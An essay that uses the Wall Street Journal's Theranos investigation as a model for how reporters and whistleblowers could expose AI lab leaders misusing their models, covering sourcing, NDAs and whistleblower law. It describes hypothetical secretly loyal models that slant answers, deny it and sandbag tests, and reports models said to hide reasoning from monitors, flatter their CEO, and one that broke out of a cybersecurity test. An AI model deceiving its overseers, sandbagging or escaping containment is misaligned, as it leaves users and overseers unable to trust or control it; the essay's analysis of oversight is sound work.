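# The Wall Street Journal's Theranos investigation as a model for exposing misuse of AI by a lab's leaders

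## Background: Theranos, the Journal's articles, and misuse of AI by company leaders

Theranos was a blood-testing company in Palo Alto, California. Elizabeth Holmes founded it in 2003, at 19, after dropping out of Stanford University. She promised that it would run the full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a finger prick. On October 15, 2015, The Wall Street Journal published *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology*, by John Carreyrou. The article showed that the company ran most of its tests on ordinary machines from other manufacturers, and that some of its staff did not trust the device it had built. Theranos later collapsed, and Holmes went to prison for fraud.

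Carreyrou managed to report on a company that guarded its technology with contracts and lawyers, and he had to work out whether its machine worked without examining it himself. Peter Conti-Brown, who teaches the case at the Wharton School, said in a discussion with Carreyrou for the school's business journal, Knowledge at Wharton, that the reporter's later book reads like Woodward and Bernstein's account of Watergate. A reporter who heard that the head of an AI company was secretly using its most powerful models for personal ends would seem to face a similar problem, with technical claims to check, a few nervous insiders, and a company that had reasons, some of them honest, for keeping outsiders away.

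### The company and its founder

By 2015 Theranos offered more than 240 tests, from cholesterol to cancer. Investors had put in more than $400 million, valuing the company at $9 billion. It had opened 45 blood-drawing centres, 42 of them around Phoenix, and most were inside Walgreens drugstores. Carreyrou told Knowledge at Wharton that the original plan was to reach Walgreens' more than 8,000 stores across the country.

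Theranos's own testing device, the Edison, was simpler than the publicity suggested. A Theranos engineer had ordered a glue-dispensing robot from a company in New Jersey, fixed a pipette to its arm, and programmed the arm to copy a lab scientist's steps. Theranos had earlier spent several years on a more ambitious design without success.

Holmes was founder, chairman and chief executive, held a majority stake, and could hire or fire anyone. Her second-in-command, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, was also her boyfriend. Employees who had worked with both of them told Carreyrou that Holmes could veto anything and always had the last say, and he rejects the view, which some people later held, that Balwani was really in charge.

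Elizabeth Holmes's control of Theranos matters to the comparison with AI companies. Employees who catch a colleague cheating can report it to the boss, but Theranos employees who thought Holmes herself was the problem could turn only to regulators and newspapers, because nobody inside the company had the power to overrule her.

### The article and the years after it

Four former employees told Carreyrou that at the end of 2014 the Edison handled only a small fraction of the tests Theranos sold (15 of them, by one former senior employee's count). Theranos had not told the public that it ran the vast majority on machines from companies such as Siemens. Internal emails confirmed that some employees doubted the Edison's accuracy. One had complained to regulators that the company was withholding awkward results from proficiency testing, a legally required check in which an outside body sends samples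 to labs and compares their results. Doctors and patients described alarming results that a second laboratory did not reproduce. Holmes did not give an interview, but Theranos replied that its work was accurate and that it followed every federal rule. Its outside lawyer, David Boies, conceded that the company was not yet using the device for all its tests, and called the transition "a journey".

The main dates run as follows.

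- December 2014: The New Yorker publishes a profile of Holmes. Carreyrou, who has covered medicine for ten years, finds it odd that a teenager with no medical training could have transformed blood testing.
- By May 2015: the Journal is asking Holmes for an interview. She declines for more than five months.
- October 15, 2015: the Journal publishes its first article.
- June 2018: federal prosecutors in San Francisco charge Holmes and Balwani with fraud.
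- January 2022: a jury convicts Holmes on three counts of wire fraud and one of conspiracy, all concerning investors.
- November 2022: Judge Edward Davila sentences her to 135 months, or eleven and a quarter years. She enters prison on May 30, 2023.
- February 2025: the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upholds the outcome in full.
- March 26, 2026: Davila cuts the sentence to 123 months.

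The last cut to Holmes's sentence, described in InvestmentNews' *Federal court cuts Holmes sentence after finding no investor suffered hardship* (2026), did not change her conviction. Davila applied a newer sentencing rule for first offenders and wrote in his order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Theranos Fraudster Elizabeth Holmes' Sentence Reduced by 1 Year* (2026), that she still does not accept responsibility. In January she had also asked the Trump administration to commute the sentence, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026). Lindsay's *Elizabeth Holmes to Be Released From Prison and Sent to Halfway House* (2026) reports that she is to move to a halfway house in Texas on August 23, 2027, and serve the rest of her term there. Her victims received notice of the move on September 23, 2026. Balwani is serving nearly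 13 years, and the Supreme Court has declined to hear his appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*.

### Secrets, and models that the public does not see

Theranos relied on nondisclosure agreements and trade secret law, which AI companies also use. A nondisclosure agreement, or NDA, is a contract that forbids a person to reveal a company's confidential information, and it binds only the people who sign it. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret, such as a recipe or a manufacturing process. The law protects trade secrets against theft or disclosure even without a signed agreement.

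A company can also cite trade secrets to avoid answering a question. When Carreyrou asked whether Theranos diluted its blood samples, which outside experts considered poor practice, the company's general counsel answered that its methods of preparing samples were trade secrets. That may have been true, but patients couldn't tell from the answer whether their results were accurate.

An AI company's secrets concern its models. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude, and a frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Very few companies build frontier models. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, reports that by April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held first place on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge.

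An AI company normally uses a new model internally before selling it. Internal deployment means the use of a model inside the company that built it, without public access. Anthropic, for example, developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. Some versions are never released. Davidson and colleagues describe "helpful-only" models, which employees use for research and which answer requests that the public version would refuse. This is not sinister, but when Davidson and colleagues wrote, no rule required a company to tell the public what its internal models could do.

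The Edison was in a similar position. A manufacturer that wants to sell a testing instrument to laboratories must first get approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Theranos kept its machines and sold only the results, so it could start testing patients without that approval. It still had to answer to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that regulates clinical laboratories.

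### What misuse by an AI company's leaders would be

Leadership misuse is the use of a company's models by its own leaders to gain illegitimate power or advantage, hidden from those entitled to know. A chief executive who uses an unreleased model to plan next year's budget gains an advantage over rivals, but no one has grounds to complain. If the same executive uses it to read a regulator's email, the regulator has grounds to complain, and so do the company's directors if nobody told them.

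Davidson and colleagues describe three ways advanced AI could help a few people take power. The most open is what they call singular loyalty, in which an AI workforce obeys one person. A chief executive could insist on this without hiding it. Rulers and executives have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse or talk to the press. An obedient AI workforce would remove that check.

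A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve a particular person or group. The model appears to work for its users while it furthers someone else's interests. The authors think an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to plant one. They say it could spread because AI systems increasingly help to build other AI systems. If one generation inside the company is secretly loyal, the person it serves can tell it to make the next generation loyal too, until loyal models are working in ministries and armies whose staff had no part in the scheme.

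Their remaining worry is that a few people inside a company might have exclusive access to AI abilities, in hacking or political strategy for instance, that nobody outside can match or even knows about. The public would get the strongest models late or not at all, for sensible safety reasons. Ordinary employees might lose access too, while a chief executive could demand an exemption.

Three hypothetical cases put this in a form that a reporter might actually meet.

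In the secret-loyalty case, a chief executive has a few trusted engineers alter a model's training, and the company then releases the model and sells it to businesses and government departments. The model does its work well and passes the usual safety tests. But when an official asks it to compare suppliers or summarise the objections to a bill the chief executive dislikes, it slants its answer in the chief executive's favour, and it denies doing so if anyone asks.

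In the covert-use case, the company has an unreleased model that is better at breaking into computer systems than anything on the market. Two or three executives run it on the company's own machines to get into a regulator's email. They also use it to plan a campaign against a senator who wants stricter rules, including which voters should see which message. No customer ever uses the model. Most of the evidence is in the company's usage logs, which the executives may control.

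In the unlocked-model case, the company's models refuse certain requests, and the company records what its staff ask for. The chief executive orders a personal version that refuses nothing and leaves no record, citing productivity or perhaps legal liability, the reasons Davidson and colleagues expect an executive to give. This is the hardest case to judge, because there may be no victim yet and researchers have legitimate uses for models without refusals. The case against the chief executive is that one person has such a model, with nobody monitoring its use, and has kept it from the board.

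All three cases are hypothetical, based on the kinds of misuse described in *AI-Enabled Coups*.

It is harder to say how near these dangers are. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the dangers they described would require AI much more advanced than what existed then. They also thought it would be very difficult to slip a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because the training took so much technical work. That judgement is now twenty months old, which is a long time in this field, and it concerned the overthrow of governments, a much bigger job than breaking into one regulator's email. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power, and they think the most plausible culprit is someone who at first wants something more modest.

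Researchers have already found models that favour the people in charge, which could easily be mistaken for a secret loyalty. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports an experiment in which eight frontier models advised a fictional company on investments that cost money at once and paid off later. Over 5,757 trials, the models tended to favour the personal incentives of the chief executive they reported to. The researchers attributed this to the reporting relationship itself, which they saw as leading the models to flatter the boss. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) found that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them.

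Neither result shows a leader doing anything wrong. Davidson and colleagues use the term "secret loyalty" for something a person plants in a model on purpose, so that the model pursues that person's interests reliably and flexibly across many situations. A transcript of a chatbot making excuses for its maker would be newsworthy, but it wouldn't show that anyone had planted such a loyalty.

### The question for the Theranos method

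From the outside, Theranos and a frontier AI company can look much alike, with powerful leaders, staff under NDAs and a technology that few people can judge. But Theranos was hiding that its machine did less than Holmes said it did, while the executives in the covert-use case would be hiding that their model does more than anyone outside suspects. Davidson and colleagues point out that a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests to conceal what it can do.

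Outsiders could also check what Theranos sold, because a doctor who doubted a result could send the patient to another laboratory. And the company needed people to run its machines, and they saw what the machines did. An AI company that hands more and more of its work to AI systems may have fewer such witnesses. Carreyrou could take both the outside checks and the witnesses for granted. Using his investigation as a model therefore requires identifying which steps depended on facts about Theranos that an AI company does not share.

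## How the reporter found insiders and judged what they said

Carreyrou started with a hunch when he read the New Yorker's profile of Holmes. In *Transcript*, the text of a radio interview with the investor Barry Ritholtz, he says Holmes's summary of how her technology worked sounded like something from a high school chemistry student. The profile also noted that Theranos had no peer-reviewed publications, meaning papers checked by other scientists before a journal prints them. Carreyrou admits that he would probably not have pursued the story if a source had not approached him.

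### From a blogger to the lab director

The source was Adam Clapper, a pathologist in Missouri who wrote a blog called Pathology Blawg in his spare time. A year earlier he had explained lab billing to Carreyrou for a series on Medicare fraud. Clapper had read the same profile, doubted that anyone could run so many tests on so little blood, and written a short sceptical post.

Richard Fuisz, a doctor and medical inventor who had once been a neighbour of the Holmes family, then got in touch with Clapper. He had patented a part of what Holmes hoped to build, and she had sued him, claiming that he and his son had taken confidential information from the law firm where the son worked. Fuisz lost, though Carreyrou came to believe that the accusation was false. The lawsuit had left Fuisz convinced that Theranos was a scam. He put Clapper in touch with Phyllis Gardner, a Stanford professor of medicine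 whom Holmes had consulted as a student. Carreyrou told Fast Company (2018) that he and Clapper both found it all interesting but rather second-hand.

But Fuisz had just made contact with a first-hand source, Theranos's laboratory director, who had recently left the company.

Carreyrou took the tip to his editor, Mike Siconolfi, in early February 2015, and Siconolfi told him to look into it for a couple of weeks and report back. Carreyrou needed about two and a half weeks to reach the lab director, according to Business Insider's *The reporter who broke the Theranos saga wide open pinpoints the moment*.

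The director was Adam Rosendorff, who had resigned in late 2014 because, he said, Holmes would not deal with quality problems in the lab. Carreyrou made the first contact, by phone, as Bloomberg Law's *Theranos Lab Director Revealed as Key Source for WSJ Expose* (2021) reports from Rosendorff's testimony at Holmes's trial. Rosendorff had spoken to a lawyer before speaking to Carreyrou, according to ABC 17 News' *Former lab director who helped reporter break Theranos story*. He was terrified and would talk only on what Carreyrou calls deep background, which generally lets a reporter use information without identifying its source. Carreyrou's book calls him Alan Beam, and his real name came out only when he testified in September 2021.

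On that first call, which lasted about an hour, Rosendorff described cheating on proficiency tests and false results going to patients. Carreyrou told The Ringer (*How John Carreyrou Exposed the Theranos Scam*) that the call convinced him he had a huge story. He published it more than seven months later, after spending much of that time looking for people who could confirm Rosendorff's account.

### Discounting a grudge

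Fuisz looked like a terrible source because he had lost a lawsuit to Holmes and had every reason to want her ruined. Carreyrou knew this, and he told Knowledge at Wharton why he listened anyway. A colleague at the Journal, who had used Fuisz as a source for front-page stories 20 or 25 years earlier, told him that Fuisz was vain and colourful but also a real medical inventor. Fuisz's suspicions also matched doubts that Carreyrou and Clapper had each formed from the profile before either spoke to him.

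Those reasons might have justified a few phone calls. Carreyrou says that knowing from the start that there was a former employee with first-hand knowledge "changed everything". Without the lab director, he says, he might have been more sceptical of Fuisz.

Fuisz's grudge was a good reason to doubt his conclusions, but he could still name someone with firsthand knowledge, and Carreyrou used him for that. The October 2015 article doesn't mention Fuisz. Gardner speaks in it under her own name about two things she knew directly, Holmes's lack of medical training and her first product idea, which was an arm patch. Carreyrou also told readers that Gardner's husband had sat on a Theranos advisory board and still owned shares. Unlike Fuisz, she was speaking against her own interest, since the family stood to lose money if people believed her.

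### What Shultz and Cheung could confirm

Tyler Shultz, who had worked at Theranos for eight months, was the grandson of George Shultz, a former secretary of state who sat on the company's board. In early 2015 he noticed that Carreyrou had looked at his LinkedIn profile, and then he received a message there. He ignored it for about four weeks. When he finally called, he used a burner phone, according to ABC Radio's podcast episode *The Whistleblower* (2019). He recalled that Carreyrou already had a lot of information and seemed likely to ask the right questions. Rosendorff's help had therefore also made it easier for Shultz to trust Carreyrou, because sources more readily trust a reporter who already knows much of the story.

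Shultz told NPR that he had looked inside the Edison and concluded that it did nothing he couldn't do by hand with a pipette (Michigan Public, *Theranos whistleblower celebrated Elizabeth Holmes verdict by 'popping champagne'*, 2022). He described pipette tips that fell off into the gears and doors that staff had to tape shut. When the lab reran tests on the same blood, the results varied widely, according to KQED. Shultz also knew that Theranos used commercial machines for its quality audits, and he had reported his concerns to New York's regulators under an alias.

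Erika Cheung joined Theranos as a lab associate in October 2013, straight out of Berkeley, and processed patients' samples. Before running them, she tested a control, a sample whose correct result the lab already knows. If a machine gets the control wrong, nobody should trust its patient results. Her controls kept failing. She told ABC Radio that her superiors' remedy was to throw out data points and keep the ones that agreed, such as the best two of six. She posted sheets beside the machines recording the errors, and somebody took them down.

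Carreyrou calls Shultz and Cheung his "corroborating sources" and says he could not have broken the story without them and Rosendorff. But Shultz and Cheung were friends who had compared notes at work, put their case to George Shultz together over dinner, and resigned within a day of each other. If one of them had misunderstood something, the other could easily have picked up the mistake. Their two accounts are still stronger evidence than one because each had seen something different firsthand. Cheung, for example, could describe failed controls without relying on anything Shultz had told her.

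Shultz had also put his complaints in writing long before he met any reporter. On April 11, 2014, he emailed Holmes to say that Theranos had doctored research and ignored failed quality checks, according to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos*. The email can't prove the machine was faulty, but it rules out the idea that he made up his concerns for the newspaper.

Carreyrou also looked for people who had never worked at Theranos. He knocked on the doors of doctors' offices around Phoenix and found a complaint from a family practitioner among Yelp reviews of the service. One of her patients agreed to meet him, according to *Don't believe the hype*, Vesely's record of a talk Carreyrou gave at a conference of health journalists. These doctors and patients had no connection with Fuisz or the former employees.

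The published article shows how much support each claim had. All four former employees said the Edison ran few of Theranos's tests, but only one gave the number as 15, which Theranos disputed. Three said that diluting blood pushed some measurements outside the range the commercial machines could handle.

A week later, according to the legal journalist Roger Parloff's *How Theranos Misled Me* (2015), the company replied that in December 2014 it had been running more than 80 tests from finger pricks, nearly all with "proprietary technologies". The former employee who counted 15 tests had also counted about 60 others that Theranos ran on diluted samples in modified commercial machines, for a total of about 75. The two sides may therefore have been counting much the same tests and disagreeing over whether an altered Siemens machine was proprietary.

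Theranos also attacked the insiders themselves. *Are the Wall Street Journal's allegations about Theranos true?* (Parloff, 2015) quotes a company statement calling them "inexperienced and disgruntled former employees" who had never been in a position to understand the technology. "Inexperienced" was a fair description of Shultz and Cheung, who were recent graduates, but a strange one of the man who had run the laboratory.

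### Doubters without an insider

Several people had doubted Theranos before Carreyrou did, some of them in print. John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, got curious after walking past the company's headquarters. On January 5, 2015, he searched PubMed, the main index of medical research, and found only two papers with Theranos employees among their authors, neither about the company's technology. *Stealth research* (Ioannidis, 2015) reported the result in the Journal of the American Medical Association. Theranos's general counsel called him, and they discussed a meeting with Holmes and a joint paper, which never happened. According to BioSpace's *Meet the Professor Who Was the First to Question Theranos' Research*, the company's side also suggested that he recant, and he declined.

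Eleftherios Diamandis, a clinical biochemist in Toronto, then questioned whether the tests were as fast, cheap and painless as Theranos promised. Mario Plebani, who ran the laboratory department at Padua's university hospital, took up Diamandis's objections in an editorial. Dark Daily (2015) described the editorial a few weeks before the Journal's article came out.

All three were right to ask, but none of them could settle the matter, because a company with a working device might also publish nothing to keep competitors from copying it. Ioannidis later complained to Carreyrou that the book had left him out. Carreyrou apologised, but answered that raising questions was different from proving a fraud. That seems right, though a little ungenerous. Benjamin Mazer, then training as a pathologist at Yale, put some of the blame on reporters. In a piece quoted by Dark Daily, he argued that earlier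 coverage would have fawned less if reporters had consulted pathologists.

Jenny Gold, a reporter for Kaiser Health News, came closer than the professors. In November 2014, after a month of negotiating with the company, she went to a Walgreens in Palo Alto to record patients for a radio feature. Gold recalls in *Reporter's Notebook* that every patient she met that morning got an ordinary needle in the arm. A Theranos press officer blamed bad luck and asked her to erase her recording of the technician who drew the blood. Then a fire alarm emptied the store, though there was no sign of a fire. Gold called outside experts. A company lawyer assured her that well over half of the tests used a finger prick, but she couldn't find out whether that was true, so she dropped the feature.

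She had seen a small part of the truth, but a few patients on one morning can't show what a company generally does. She had nobody inside the company to tell her what happened to the blood after it left the store.

Parloff's failure is more instructive, because he had far more access. In his June 2014 Fortune cover story, which helped make Holmes famous, he wrote that Theranos offered 200 tests without a syringe. Eighteen months later he went back through his notes to find out how he had got this wrong. The company's online menu had grown from about 100 tests to 214 while he was reporting the story, and he had assumed that each new test ran on Theranos's own device. Theranos had also shown him what looked like validation studies for scores of tests, and he admits that he lacked the expertise to judge them.

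He had also heard that some customers were having blood drawn with a needle, and asked Holmes why. She told him it helped the company handle volume. He couldn't see how, and when he asked again, he was told that his question was getting into trade secrets. He left the exchange out of his article.

In 2015 Parloff thought that Holmes had misled him on purpose without quite lying. In November 2021, with ten hours of recorded interviews to draw on, he testified that she had lied to him about the technology, according to Fortune (2021). He had asked good questions, but he put them to Holmes, who had the most to lose from an honest answer, and his account mentions no former employee who might have answered differently. Others had trusted her too. The Journal itself was the first publication to bring her to public attention, in a 2013 interview by one of its opinion writers, Carreyrou told MPR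 News' *On the 'Bad Blood' of Theranos* (2018).

### Insiders at AI companies

Many people at AI companies talk to reporters. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on November 24, 2026, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. She reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some of her sources said that the most advanced models hid their reasoning or made up a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models. In replies that Mills printed, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements, and Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

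Mills drew on two dozen sources, compared with Carreyrou's four former employees, but was mainly reporting a mood. Two dozen frightened employees are good evidence of what employees fear, even if none of them is named. The claim that models conceal their reasoning is harder to assess, because a reader can't tell how many of the sources had watched it happen and how many had heard about it from a colleague. The complaint that executives might put profit before safety was a worry about their judgement, and none of the claims was that an executive had secretly used a model for personal ends.

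The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which advises insiders on raising concerns, has collected press stories that rely on anonymous insiders. Its report *Anonymous Sources* covers 30 selected cases from March 2025 to February 2026, 16 of them related to AI safety. AIWI says anonymous disclosures in that year outnumbered all the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade. The cases show that speaking anonymously to the press has become common, but because AIWI selected them, they can't show how often insiders speak or how often they are right.

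The number of insiders behind a story ranged from one to more than 30. The largest group was xAI workers who labelled data for its chatbot, Grok, and described users' requests for child sexual abuse material. They saw these requests in their work, much as Cheung saw failed controls. A single Meta employee was enough for a story about the company allowing its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children, because the story was based on a 200-page internal document that Meta confirmed was real.

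AIWI also lists a long investigation of the head of a lab, which the Journal published in March 2025. The report, by Keach Hagey, the author of a book on Sam Altman and OpenAI, drew on more than 250 interviews with named and anonymous insiders. It described executives who had collected dozens of examples of alleged lies by Altman, with screenshots. This shows that reporters can cover an AI chief's conduct in depth, but the allegations were largely about what Altman had told other people, including his own board. Those people could later repeat his statements to a reporter, whereas no one else is present to do that when an executive uses a model alone.

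The case on AIWI's list that comes closest to leadership misuse is a Reuters report from April 2025. Trump administration officials had reportedly told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that DOGE, the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, was using Grok to scan employees' messages for hostility to Trump or Musk. Musk's company xAI made Grok. The agency denied the claim. Reuters had spoken to nearly 20 people with knowledge of DOGE's operations, including federal employees. The story came out because people who had been warned about the scanning passed the warning on. A reporter looking into an AI company might do well to start with the people a model was allegedly used against.

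Reporters investigating AI companies will also get tips from people like Fuisz, including rivals, former partners and opponents in court. Those tips deserve the same treatment Carreyrou gave Fuisz's. He followed it to someone with first-hand knowledge and did not rely on Fuisz as evidence.

### How many people would know

About 70 former Theranos employees eventually helped Carreyrou with his book. He came to think that Holmes and Balwani were chiefly responsible for the wrongdoing and that a small circle around them enabled it. Everyone else, he thought, was trying to do an honest job on a machine that didn't work. Shultz called the state of the technology an "open secret", and staff joked about it on nights out. These were very good conditions for a reporter, because dozens of people knew about the fault and had no wrongdoing of their own to hide.

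Theranos could not have avoided this, because it needed people to load the samples, run the controls and answer the doctors who complained. The executives in the covert-use case, who use an unreleased model to break into a regulator's email, need far less help. If AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) break in, read the messages and draft the campaign against the senator, no junior employee has to do any of it.

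A reporter's chance of finding sources depends heavily on how many people know. For a rough estimate, suppose each of them has a 3 percent chance of talking to a reporter, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people talks is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is about 88 percent with 70 people and about 9 percent with three. But the reporter needs at least two of them to corroborate the story, which lowers the chance to about 62 percent with 70 people and roughly a quarter of one percent with three.

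The 3 percent figure is invented, and real people don't decide independently. Cheung and Shultz, for example, plainly encouraged each other. Still, assuming equal chances probably overstates how likely members of the small group are to come forward, because they are likely to be accomplices who must consider their own liability.

A serious reply to this argument is that even if automation replaces the people who do the work, other people still keep the systems running, and a reporter should look for them on LinkedIn. A frontier model runs on many expensive chips, which people other than the chief executive look after. Infrastructure teams may notice a large job that nobody has accounted for. Security staff watch for unusual traffic leaving the network, which an attack on a government mail server could well produce. Usage logs record who asked a model for what, and an executive who wants the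 logging turned off has to ask someone to do it, so that person knows about the request.

This helps most with the unlocked model, the chief executive's personal version that refuses nothing and leaves no record, because whoever sets up the exemption becomes a witness and may have no stake in keeping quiet. It helps least with a secret loyalty, where the people who altered the training are trusted accomplices and everyone else sees a model that works normally. The covert-use case falls somewhere between, and depends largely on whether the executives control the logs and whether people or AI agents read them.

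These witnesses would also know less than Cheung did. She could tell something was wrong because she had a sample with a known answer and the machine gave a different one. An engineer who notices an unlogged account and a spike in computing may have seen misuse, or a confidential research project that the engineer isn't entitled to know about. The reporter might need a second person who knows whose account it was, and a third who knows what the computing produced.

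## What nondisclosure agreements could and could not stop

Every one of those witnesses would have signed a nondisclosure agreement, as Carreyrou's sources had. KQED reported that Theranos accused Tyler Shultz of leaking trade secrets and breaking his nondisclosure agreement. The company also pressed many departing employees to sign severance agreements that limited what they could say about it, according to Mondaq's *Theranos Whistleblower Claims Fraud Is Not A Trade Secret*. IPWatchdog's *The Dark Side of Secrecy* (2019) describes a need-to-know policy within Theranos so strict that the people running the machines didn't know what the engineers were doing to fix them. Some could therefore go on believing that another team was making the real breakthrough.

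Shultz talked anyway, and his reasons had little to do with the contract. *Inside a Whistleblower's Ordeal* (Smith, 2025) reports that he told a panel in Dallas that his team had tried the company's syphilis test on themselves and more than 20 percent got a false positive. They laughed about it, but when Theranos approved the test for patients, he felt sick, because he was sure his work would hurt somebody. He took his doubts to colleagues, managers, a vice-president, Holmes and his grandfather, hoping one of them would prove him wrong. Balwani replied to one email about the science by calling him ignorant and arrogant.

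Whistleblowers usually seem to try an official channel before they approach the press. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, by a journalist who covered Edward Snowden's documents for the Guardian, says this was true of almost all the whistleblowers he has dealt with. An NDA makes talking riskier, but it doesn't remove the reason to talk, and a company that ignores internal complaints makes that reason stronger.

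Carreyrou could promise to keep a source's name out of the paper, as he did for Rosendorff, but he couldn't promise that Theranos wouldn't guess it. Shultz's burner phone didn't protect him. Fraud Conference News' *Theranos Whistleblower Risked His Relationship with His Family to Expose Fraud* reports that about a month after he first called, before the Journal had published anything, his grandfather told him that Holmes was accusing him of giving trade secrets to the paper. A reporter has to put questions to a company, and a detail in a question can point to the few people who knew it. If only three people know what a chief executive did with a model, a promise of anonymity gives them very little protection.

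The law only partly protects a reporter's promise to keep a source's name secret. Under California's shield law, a judge cannot hold a journalist in contempt for refusing to name a source. Federal courts offer less protection. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment gives reporters no right to refuse a grand jury's questions. The newspaper has not signed a nondisclosure agreement, and since *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) it can generally publish information of public concern that someone else obtained unlawfully, provided that it broke no law itself. The legal risk of talking therefore falls mostly on the source, who usually has much less money than the newspaper or the company.

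### "Fraud is not a trade secret"

When the Journal identified Shultz in November 2016, he answered Theranos's accusation with "Fraud is not a trade secret" (reproduced on the blog Super Punch, 2016). The argument is that the law protects trade secrets to reward people who discover or build something useful. A company builds nothing useful by deceiving its customers, so it has no secret that deserves protection.

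That is a good moral argument but a weaker legal one. On a literal reading, a successful fraud fits the definition of a trade secret fairly well, because its value depends on secrecy. Keeping investors from learning how few tests the Edison ran was worth a great deal to Holmes. To deny protection, a court or legislature has to decide that the public's interest in exposing wrongdoing outweighs the company's interest in secrecy.

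Evidence of fraud also tends to come mixed with real secrets. A former employee who explained how Theranos altered Siemens machines to take diluted samples would reveal both a deception and a laboratory method. An NDA normally covers every kind of confidential information, so a company could lose its trade secret claim and still sue for breach of contract.

American courts sometimes refuse to enforce NDAs against whistleblowers. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that US law generally lets adults sign away whatever rights they like, unless the contract would violate an important public policy. Judges weigh the interest in enforcing the contract against the public interest in not enforcing it.

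In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), a federal appeals court refused to enforce a surveying firm's promise to keep its results confidential. The firm had found that its client's oil well strayed under a neighbour's land, and had told the neighbour. But in *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California upheld a judgment for breach of contract against an employee who believed her company was defrauding the government and had copied about eleven gigabytes of its files. The court ruled against her because she had taken far more than she could have needed for her claim.

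A source can learn from these cases to take little and to choose the recipient carefully. But neither whistleblower had gone to a newspaper, and Shultz could not have predicted from either case how a judge would treat him. That would depend on whether the wrongdoing was real, how much he revealed, and whether a regulator would have done as well as a reporter, and a court might settle those points years later. LawAI notes that, similarly, even a whistleblower with a lawyer often can't predict whether judge-made law will protect them from being fired.

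Meanwhile, the source has to pay for lawyers. Shultz was right about Theranos, but he and his parents still spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. Smith reports that Shultz's parents told him they would sell their house to defend him and begged him not to make them do it.

### Whom an insider may tell

Legislatures have removed some of this uncertainty, but nearly always only for disclosures to particular recipients. An engineer who describes the same misconduct to an official and to a reporter can have strong protection for the first disclosure and none for the second.

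| Law | Status in late 2026 | Disclosures it protects | Telling a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (US) | In force since 2016 | Trade secrets given in confidence to an official or a lawyer, to report a suspected violation of law | Not protected |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 (US) | In force since 2011 | Reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission about possible securities violations | Not protected |
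| Labor Code section 1102.5 (California) | In force | Reports of lawbreaking to a government agency or inside the company | Not protected |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Certain employees' reports of catastrophic risk, or of breaches of SB 53, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or inside the company | Not protected |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | A bill, still pending in August 2026 | Reports of lawbreaking or serious danger to government or inside the company | Would not be protected |
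| Whistleblower Directive (EU) | In force; extends to the AI Act since August 2026 | Reports of breaches of EU law to the employer or an authority | Protected on conditions |
| Employment Rights Act 1996 (UK) | In force | Reports of crimes, dangers and some other wrongs to the employer or a regulator | Protected on conditions |

In the United States, regulators are the safest recipients of confidential information. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person who discloses a trade secret to an official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law, is immune from civil suits and criminal charges over that disclosure. The act became law in May 2016, so it was not available to people deciding in 2015 whether to talk about Theranos.

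The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices investment fraud, and its Rule 21F-17 already existed by then. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It covers private companies as well as listed ones. It suited the Theranos case well, since the jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors. Shultz filed a claim with the SEC in his early twenties, and a decade later he said he still didn't know whether he would ever get a reward. In California, section 1102.5 also protects employees from retaliation when they report a violation of any federal, state or local law.

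All these protections require the insider to suspect that somebody broke a law, which is easier to show in some of the hypothetical cases than in others. Breaking into a regulator's email is a crime, so an engineer who reports the covert-use case to the authorities would have a strong claim to protection. A secret loyalty in a model sold to government departments might well be fraud on the buyers, though a prosecutor would have to make that argument. The chief executive with an unlocked model may have broken no law, so an engineer who reported it would have a much weaker claim.

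California passed SB 53 in September 2025 partly to protect warnings about dangers that are not yet illegal. But the danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the act covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An infrastructure engineer who noticed an unexplained computing job would probably not be covered.

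The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would lower the bar to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also make any contract that waives its protections unenforceable. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, extending it to contractors. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call the amendment the Act's best chance of reaching a vote. Congress had not passed the Act when they wrote on August 20. They cite an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned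 the government.

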